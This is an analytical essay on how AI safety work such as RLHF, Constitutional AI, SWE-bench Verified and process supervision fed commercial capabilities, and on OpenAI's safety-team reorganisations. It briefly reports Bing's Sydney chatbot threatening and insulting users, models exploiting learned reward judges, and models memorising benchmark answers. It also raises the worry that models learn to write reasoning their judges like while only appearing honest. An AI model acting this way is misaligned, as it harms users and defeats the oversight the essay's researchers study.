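### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

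*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, started from a safety problem. Reinforcement learning needs a score to maximise, and nobody knows how to write a good one for a task like cleaning a table. A simple formula often rewards behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between human values and the goals of AI systems.

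Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers didn't know how to specify with a formula. People judged less than 1% of what the system did in training.

Christiano didn't think RLHF would be enough to control very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what such systems do. He wanted to work on fixes such as debate between AI systems. But most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong with it later. He also couldn't build the fixes until the basic method worked.

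Christiano turned to language models almost at once, but the work took longer than he had planned. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to get from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018. The team built a lot of infrastructure for working with large models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2, and finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's product. Ryan Lowe later led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over from him.

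#### InstructGPT

OpenAI's first well-known result from applying RLHF to its product was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called it a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. They started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They trained the model to copy answers that people had written to some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which is efficient because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. They used a further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model.

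Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The test prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts, so the result shows that people liked how the smaller model responded to the requests OpenAI was getting. The model had not become cleverer than GPT-3, and on several standard benchmarks RLHF made it worse, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

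This is a problem for the performance test. In 2022, a manager who judged the project by benchmark scores would have concluded that it slightly reduced capability, and might have approved it for a safety-only researcher, even though it made the model much more useful to customers.

InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should have come only from text the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but was considerably more toxic when the prompt asked for something toxic. It followed instructions better, including harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking training data.

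Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. As a safety team, they had reason to care about cost, since companies may not adopt an expensive alignment technique, but they had also shown their employer a cheap way to improve its product.

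OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training it on conversations with a similar method. According to the podcast notes for *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Schulman, who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, led its creation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which they thought was the fastest growth of any consumer internet application in 20 years.

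### Constitutional AI

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had used an AI model and about ten written principles to train a harmless assistant, without asking people to identify harmful answers.

The method begins with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Then it criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and a new model learns to copy the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better. Those choices are used to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. Anthropic kept human choices for helpfulness and used AI choices only for harmlessness.

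Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. Part of that advantage came from instructing the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, since evasiveness was the main fault of Anthropic's earlier models.

Bai and colleagues had a serious safety motive. People may be unable to supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task, so researchers need to learn how AI can help. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. But their other aims would have suited a product team just as well. They wanted an assistant that explains its refusals and doesn't dodge harmless questions, and a way to change its behaviour without collecting new labels each time.

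Constitutional AI is a dual-use method, and its most reusable part is the AI judge. The principles the judge applies don't have to concern harm. A company could write "choose the clearer answer" and get cheap training data for a better product. That doesn't make the research a mistake, but a safety-only researcher who helped invent the method would have had no control over which principles other people wrote.

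### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, when ChatGPT was drawing wide attention, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. His main argument was that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. Warnings that RLHF will eventually fail persuade few people unless someone has built it and seen it fail. Debate and several other proposals also use the same ingredients, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge. He also thought safety researchers who never put ideas into practice would be poor at telling which ideas are too complicated to work.

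He accepted that RLHF makes models more useful and so more profitable, but thought this had sped up AI very little. He reasoned that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so they should account for only a small share of capability gains. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI, on both RLHF and early language models, had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. That might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. It would also put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten.

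He also thought other people would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. Companies could get much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and he expected them to have more commercial reason to improve on that as models got better. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, he thought, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster when they discovered what it could do. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

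Christiano defended some of what people call RLHF research, but he wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He rejected the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

### Habryka's $10 billion reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, answered in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which Habryka guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, on top of the effect of GPT-3. He said he had spent two years warning people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and that they had defended the work by denying this.

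Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but much of the disagreement was over which total to compare it with. Habryka included all internal AI spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, and put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, a share Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano then guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go to projects aimed directly at AGI.

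These numbers are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's guess for everything he did at OpenAI was a few days. Nobody measured any of this, but the dispute is narrower than "$10 billion" suggests. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT and how soon someone else would have used it.

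#### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its being free and easy to use, to an underlying model that was better than GPT-3, and to most people not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI would have had a similar success without preference learning, if it had trained the model only to imitate good conversations.

Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, the same probability as in the example with scores of 2 and 1, which is a clear but not transformative improvement. Christiano similarly thought that two later OpenAI models, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, differed only modestly. However, the second had learned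 from answers that reviewers rated highly, so it had used human feedback too.

A company decides whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka argued that RLHF's great advantage was control, because earlier chatbots had failed when they said something outrageous in public. In February 2023 he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had been threatening and insulting its users. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka said, RLHF was the difference between a product a company can sell and one it can't. Another commenter replied that Sydney seemed badly trained by any standard, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka's general point is a good one, but the cause of Sydney's behavior is too uncertain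 for the case to be strong evidence.

#### How long others would have taken

Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He pointed to Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and liked making useful things, so Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have declined if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted an example of a laboratory that had developed RLHF without any link to Christiano's circle. He knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had done so, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

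DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because it had RLHF in time but did not develop it independently. It announced its chatbot Sparrow two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Claude as a system that uses the method. But Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and DeepMind staff had helped write the 2017 paper.

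After ChatGPT succeeded, other major developers adopted RLHF. By 2023 it was central to GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. This shows that RLHF was easy to copy once OpenAI had published the method and proved that it made money, but not that others would have invented it soon. Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

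Someone would probably have combined human feedback with language models before long, because the problem was obvious to anyone who tried to sell GPT-3. But it could easily have taken another year or more, which would have delayed ChatGPT by much more than a few days. Powerful AI wouldn't necessarily have arrived a year later, since chips, data and larger models were improving anyway.

Another commenter pointed out that, by this argument, doing the work early achieved nothing for safety either, since other people would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that most research makes a difference by getting things done sooner and better. That is true, but it means he can't use inevitability to dismiss the harm and still claim the full benefit.

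#### What Christiano thought he got wrong

Christiano found the criticism about timing most convincing. He had wanted RLHF early so that he could start on debate and similar methods, which he expected to show interesting results on fairly small language models. He underestimated the size needed by about a factor of 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even with GPT-3, so he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on research that suited smaller models.

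He also thought his critics were wrong to target RLHF. He thought the stronger complaint was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models in the first place. Irving's team had to build tools for training large models before it could study human feedback on them, and a company can use those tools for other purposes. A researcher considering a similar project should therefore look at the engineering it needs as well as its published result.

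### Who runs preference learning in 2026

Preference learning is now a routine part of post-training. Laboratories use it mainly for qualities that a program can't check, such as clarity, tone and whether the model refuses the right requests. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described a reward model as "just a vibe check", in a comment that Willison, a software developer, reposted on his blog. Karpathy meant that it rewards what people seem to like rather than a real objective, such as winning a game. He added that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real objectives at scale on open-ended tasks. Laboratories have since made large gains by using reinforcement learning with real objectives where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Preference learning has therefore become less important for raw capability, but not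 for making a model pleasant and safe enough to sell.

None of the three leading companies publishes a chart showing which teams own its reward models. Their job adverts suggest that post-training groups run preference learning and safety staff contribute to it. At OpenAI, for example, the Alignment Science team still works on instruction following, InstructGPT's original subject. A researcher who joins any of these companies to improve preference learning should expect the people who train the commercial model to use the results.

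### The signs visible by 2020

The early signs of commercial use were weak. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) said that learning goals from people would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", which is a claim about capability. The method was also cheap and didn't need expert labellers. But many papers promise wide application, and a simulated robot that could do a backflip had no commercial value. Debate had similar origins and some of the same supporters, and it had not become a product by the time of Christiano's defence. In 2017, a rule against any safety method that might one day be useful would have excluded nearly all of this research.

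The move to language models in 2018 and 2019 was a better warning. The team was now working on the same kind of model that OpenAI was scaling up, and building tools for that work. A researcher could have asked then who else would use those tools. The signs were strong by 2020, when OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, the method seemed ready for production, and members of the safety team were starting to deploy it.

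Christiano was open about the commercial value of this work. That year, in the job advertisement *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, he wrote that the model's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line" because customers were already using it. They wanted a model that tried to help them, but GPT-3 only predicted the next word. He presented the work's commercial value as an advantage of the job, since it gave the team real problems to work on and money to hire people.

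That sentence was the most useful sign because it described a problem that paying customers already had and the safety team was about to solve. Debate addressed a problem that no customer had yet, so the same sign would not have flagged it. Someone who objected to product work could have applied to study debate or AI-written criticism instead, or asked to stay with the research team when Lowe's group split off. Anyone who read the advert and joined to work on RLHF itself had little reason to be surprised when OpenAI sold the result.

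## Evaluations and training infrastructure that served capabilities

Safety researchers who stay away from preference learning can still end up helping capability teams, because safety staff build tests and tools that help those teams measure how good a model is and improve it. Coding benchmarks are the clearest example, because a test of whether an AI system could do complex work without supervision also tests whether it is a good programmer.

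### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked model autonomy as one of the dangers. A key part of the "medium" risk level was the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help. OpenAI wanted to measure this with SWE-bench, a benchmark from a group at Princeton, but found that some of the tasks were close to impossible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the benchmark therefore understated what models could do. A company relying on such a test might wrongly conclude that its model is still below the risk threshold.

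Each task starts with a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and a copy of the code from before the fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The tests can be unfair because the projects' developers wrote them for their own fix. In one task, a model could pass only by producing a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

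OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers checked each task and rated from 0 to 3 how vague the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI then kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour.

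GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set, compared with 16% in the original. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the gain, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the original set contained impossible tasks.

### From risk test to progress measure

SWE-bench Verified became a standard score for companies to report when launching frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Evals team, called it one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks in an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who helped create the benchmark, said benchmarks become popular when they measure something important and models solve perhaps 20% of the tasks, which gives people something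 to improve their models on. SWE-bench Verified was also cheap to run because a computer could check the answers.

Glaese led the alignment, human data and Codex teams at the time. The staff who could gain most from a good coding test therefore reported to the same executive as the alignment researchers.

A benchmark can shape a model even if nobody trains on its tasks. If a team repeatedly compares two training recipes and keeps the one that scores higher, after fifty such choices the recipe has adapted to the benchmark. When the benchmark's tasks are fixing reported bugs, a team can also turn other bug reports into thousands of similar exercises and use the automatic tests as the reward in reinforcement learning. Brand and Denain note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that public collections of bug reports and fixes already exist.

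Developers also tune their models to particular scaffolds. Brand and Denain found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model solved 33% of the tasks with their tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. A company that wants a better score can work on the scaffold without improving the model, and only some of that work will help customers.

#### Why OpenAI dropped it

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a specific detail, such as a function name, that the bug report never mentioned.

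That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The year before, Brand and Denain had inspected 40 tasks that leading systems failed and estimated an overall error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's reviewers examined tasks more closely. They checked only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the true figure could be higher than 16%.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter it seemed to remember from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or details of the bug reports for some tasks.

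This is good evidence that benchmark material was in the training data, but it doesn't show that anyone trained on the test deliberately, since the tasks came from popular public code that most developers use for training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to, and stopped reporting the scores in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Scores on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

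### Did the benchmark speed up progress?

The evidence shows that developers widely used SWE-bench Verified to judge progress, and that scores influence what they work on. Glaese said this, and OpenAI wrote that flawed evaluations can affect "research priorities". The benchmark may have made coding models improve faster, but this is an inference, since nobody has compared a company that used it with a similar one that didn't.

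If SWE-bench Verified advanced capabilities, the effect was probably small. By August 2024, before OpenAI released its version, the best agents were solving 20% of the original SWE-bench and 43% of a shorter version. Customers wanted better coding tools anyway, and without SWE-bench Verified, developers would have used the older versions or cleaned them up privately. OpenAI's work may have saved them some time on impossible tasks, though near the end of the benchmark's use it also encouraged them to pursue gains that meant very little.

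Defenders of such benchmarks usually argue that risk thresholds are useless without them. A company can't follow a rule about models that do an engineer's job unless it can tell when a model does one. A careless test can be very wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on the shorter version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

I find this a convincing reason to build the test, but not to publish the tasks. Watkins said that the code used in advanced AI research is mostly proprietary, so OpenAI probably wouldn't release tests based on it. A private test gives other developers less to optimise for, but outsiders have to trust the company's own score, which is a problem if regulators or employees need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. An independent organisation could hold the tasks and publish only the results, though the company's training staff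 would still learn something from each score.

Some benchmarks make better targets for developers than others. OpenAI's other benchmarks for tracking whether AI could automate AI research include MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate research papers. Both give a developer specific skills to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team helped develop, gives a developer much less guidance on what to improve.

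That method assigns each model a capability, $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D$, and a steepness, $a$. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, using roughly this formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Reward models use the same curve, so if $a$ is 1 and capability exceeds difficulty by one point, the expected score is again 73%. Because each model shares benchmarks with some other models, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

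ASAT wanted to spot an acceleration in AI progress and to give governments and companies measurements that work across developers. A developer can use the index to advertise a model, but the index contains no tasks to train on, and a low score doesn't show what to fix. Other organisations also publish composite indices, so capability teams would probably have lost little without ASAT's work.

### Process supervision

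A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a reward model to detect such errors. Outcome supervision trains it only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision uses human labels for each step of the solution, which also show where a mistake occurred.

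The process-supervised model estimates the probability that each step is correct, $p$, and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A five-step solution scores 0.77 if the reward model gives each step a 95% probability of being correct. If the probability for just one step drops to 30% and the other four stay at 95%, the score falls to 0.24.

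The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. It mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that its current reward model scored highly, because those revealed the model's errors. In a smaller experiment, this way of choosing solutions made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

To test the reward models, the team had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. The solution chosen with process supervision was correct for 78.2% of the 500 held-out problems from a competition mathematics dataset. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, accuracy was 72.9% with process supervision, 63.8% with outcome supervision, and 61.3% with the most common answer.

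Those two reward models were trained on different data, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. The team repeated it with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers and keeping everything else the same. Process supervision still performed better. Researchers at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, had earlier found little difference on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues thought this was because the advantage appears only with a lot of step-by-step feedback.

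#### How far safety was the purpose

Lightman and colleagues gave several safety reasons for their method. People can check reasoning more easily than they can guess what produced an answer, and a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. The safer method also performed better, which they called a "negative alignment tax", and they hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it.

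But performance was at least as important a goal. Hunter Lightman said in a talk on the OpenAI forum that his team, MathGen, aimed to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) first reports a record in mathematical problem solving and then adds the alignment benefit. A reader of a LessWrong post with the same title objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and tested safety only by analogy.

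The reader was right about the experiments, which measured correct answers and did not test whether process supervision made a model less likely to deceive anyone. Someone in a safety-only role could have joined the project for its alignment argument, but under the performance test, the project would have counted as capability work from the start.

It was also easy to guess that the reward model would next be used to train the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately used it only to choose between solutions, but they called such training "a natural next step".

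#### The connection to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The best evidence connecting o1 to the 2023 paper is the overlap in staff. Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever all worked on the paper and are among the 21 people OpenAI lists as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research. MathGen is also linked to a later OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who worked on that model, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team.

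The evidence that o1 used process supervision itself is much weaker, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training. Other researchers did adopt the idea to improve performance. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the expensive human labels with automatic ones, and *LeanPRM* (2026) extends step-by-step checking to proofs written in ordinary language.

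Yet DeepSeek showed with R1, released in January 2025, that rewarding the final answer was enough to train a strong reasoner. It had also tried process reward models, but reported that their benefits didn't justify the extra computation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies another drawback. A process reward model is a learned judge, so the model in training can exploit its mistakes, whereas a program that checks the answer leaves less to exploit.

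Reasoning models would probably have arrived at about the same time without the 2023 paper. MathGen's experience may have helped OpenAI develop them first, which is a weaker claim than saying a safety method made o1 possible.

The safety argument for supervising each step of a model's reasoning has also weakened. Safety teams now rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and many researchers worry that rewarding the reasoning directly will teach a model to write what its judges like. That is a reason not to supervise each step, at least when the company also needs the steps as evidence.

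### Did safety staff build GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Critics of Anthropic sometimes argue that its founders started the race they warn about, because they built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI while calling themselves safety researchers. Much of this is true. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 paper with five others, and the contribution list in the 2020 GPT-3 paper credits him with designing and leading the research. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, also helped found Anthropic.

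However, they weren't the only people responsible. Alec Radford had created the first GPT model and led the work on its successor with Amodei. Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling this kind of model, and OpenAI's leaders supplied the money and the chips. Neither paper presents its model mainly as a tool for alignment research. The GPT-3 paper emphasises that larger models are better at learning new tasks from a few examples, which is clearly a capability result.

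#### What the participants said about their motives

According to a transcript of an Anthropic video, Amodei told the company's other founders that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another founder, added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought forecasting AI trends would make people take both the team and safety more seriously.

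Amodei's later account of his motive for RLHF is credible because he said something similar at the time. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and have a meaningful conversation with about human values.

It was only part of the reason. Anthropic says that several of its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had believed strongly in both scaling and alignment. Hao also reports that by the time of GPT-3, Amodei saw larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, to extend OpenAI's lead.

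According to Hao, Amodei planned to scale quickly but delay the model's release so that OpenAI had time to make it safe. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei and others later complained to board members that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had settled that decision in advance while letting people who disagreed think they had a say. Building the model partly for safety research had given them no control over when OpenAI would sell it.

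GPT-3 is a good argument against relying on the purpose test. Amodei's team had sincere safety reasons for training it, so a manager who asked only about purpose could have approved the project, while one who applied the performance test would have rejected it.

#### Who else would have done it

Other companies were scaling up language models before GPT-3. Google had one with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Both came after GPT-2, so they may have been partly a response to it, but Google had invented the underlying design and had plenty of computing power.

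GPT-3 was ten times larger than any comparable model. Hao argues that nobody else would have spent so much on such an uncertain idea, and that even Google held back until ChatGPT succeeded. Critics have guessed that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years. Given how quickly models were growing in 2019, one or two years seems more likely to me, though nobody can measure it.

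Some people at OpenAI argued that scaling up early was safer. If developers wait while chips keep improving, someone can later scale up very suddenly, and society gets less time to adjust. Paul Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect was real and large. The objection is that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so early scaling can increase the later supply it was meant to use up. Both effects are plausible, and a safety researcher at the time couldn't have known which would be larger.

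### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic was recruiting for work on automated alignment research by January 2026, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned something similar in 2023. Proponents argue that capable AI may arrive before human researchers have made it safe, so the researchers need help from AI systems that can work quickly and in large numbers.

Most of the system's skills would also apply to capability research, because in either field it has to propose an experiment, write the training code, run it, understand the results and decide what to try next.

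Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in 2023, is a good example of the overlap. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, imitating a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They measure how much of the gap between the two the strong model makes up:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

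Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% on a test, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak supervisor, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. An automated researcher that raises this fraction has found a better way to train a strong model on poor labels. The method would help people supervise advanced AI, and any company with poor training data would want it too.

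Automation may help capability work more than safety work. A program can check whether a model solved more mathematics problems, so an automated researcher can try thousands of ideas and keep the best. It is much harder to check whether a model has become more honest or has only learned to look honest. Weak-to-strong training avoids part of this problem by using tasks with known answers, but the situations that worry alignment researchers most have no known answers.

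How much the safety team adds to this risk depends on what it builds. If researchers give an existing model tools and a list of alignment problems, the model already had most of the research skill. If they train the model to be a better researcher, they improve a general skill that the company can use for any purpose. The team could keep its alignment datasets and scoring rules to itself, but it can't easily limit a skill to one application once that skill is part of a shared model.

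OpenAI tracks research automation as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, as Watkins explained to Latent Space. Its safety staff therefore test for the same ability that makes an automated alignment researcher useful. AI companies have strong reasons to automate capability research whether or not their safety teams help, which weakens the case for abstaining and strengthens the case for making sure alignment research benefits too. That argument is less reassuring for someone in a safety-only role whose own contribution would be training the model shared by both kinds of research.

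### Purpose, use and counterfactual

| Case | Original purpose | Later user | Evidence for the link | Likely counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Measure autonomy as a risk | Developers of coding models | Strong for use as a progress measure; faster progress is inferred | Older or private coding tests, with a slight delay at most |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Detect faster AI progress and support governance | Anyone comparing models | Clear for public use; weak for any effect on capabilities | Other composite indices |
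| Process supervision | Better reasoning and safer training | Researchers improving mathematical reasoning | Shared staff with o1; use of the method in o1 is unconfirmed | Reasoning models at about the same time, using outcome rewards |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Capability, forecasting and a base for RLHF | OpenAI's product teams, then competitors | Strong, from the papers and participants' accounts | Similar models later, perhaps by one or two years |
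| Automated alignment researchers | Speed up alignment research | Potentially capability teams | Inferred from the similarity of the work | Companies automate capability research anyway |

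## When safety teams are merged or dissolved, and when people leave

A researcher who has worked only on safety for years can still end up working for a capability team when a company reorganises. Most safety-only arrangements are informal, and depend on a manager who remembers what the researcher was promised and a team where requests for capability work would seem out of place. A reorganisation can remove both, even if nobody meant to end the arrangement. The researcher then has to either leave or renegotiate with a new manager, who may need staff to finish a training run.

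### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has the longest public record of reorganising its safety staff. At the end of 2023, its three main safety groups were Preparedness, Superalignment and Safety Systems. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of current products.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its broader research organisation. The company had failed to give the team the computing power it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later said that some of those who stayed had joined teams that permitted similar projects (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). They could continue working on the same subject, but they now needed a manager's permission for work that had been their old team's whole purpose.

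In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that some of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon after. She named his departure and the end of the team as factors, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. This is the most direct public statement by any of these people that a reorganisation contributed to a resignation.

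OpenAI next disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, as Data Phoenix reported, so it is misleading to call it the successor to Superalignment, as some journalists have. OpenAI probably lost some internal discussion of its purpose when it closed the team, but not much alignment research.

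#### The merger with research

The largest change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

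*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Chen gave speed as the reason. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Chen said separately that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

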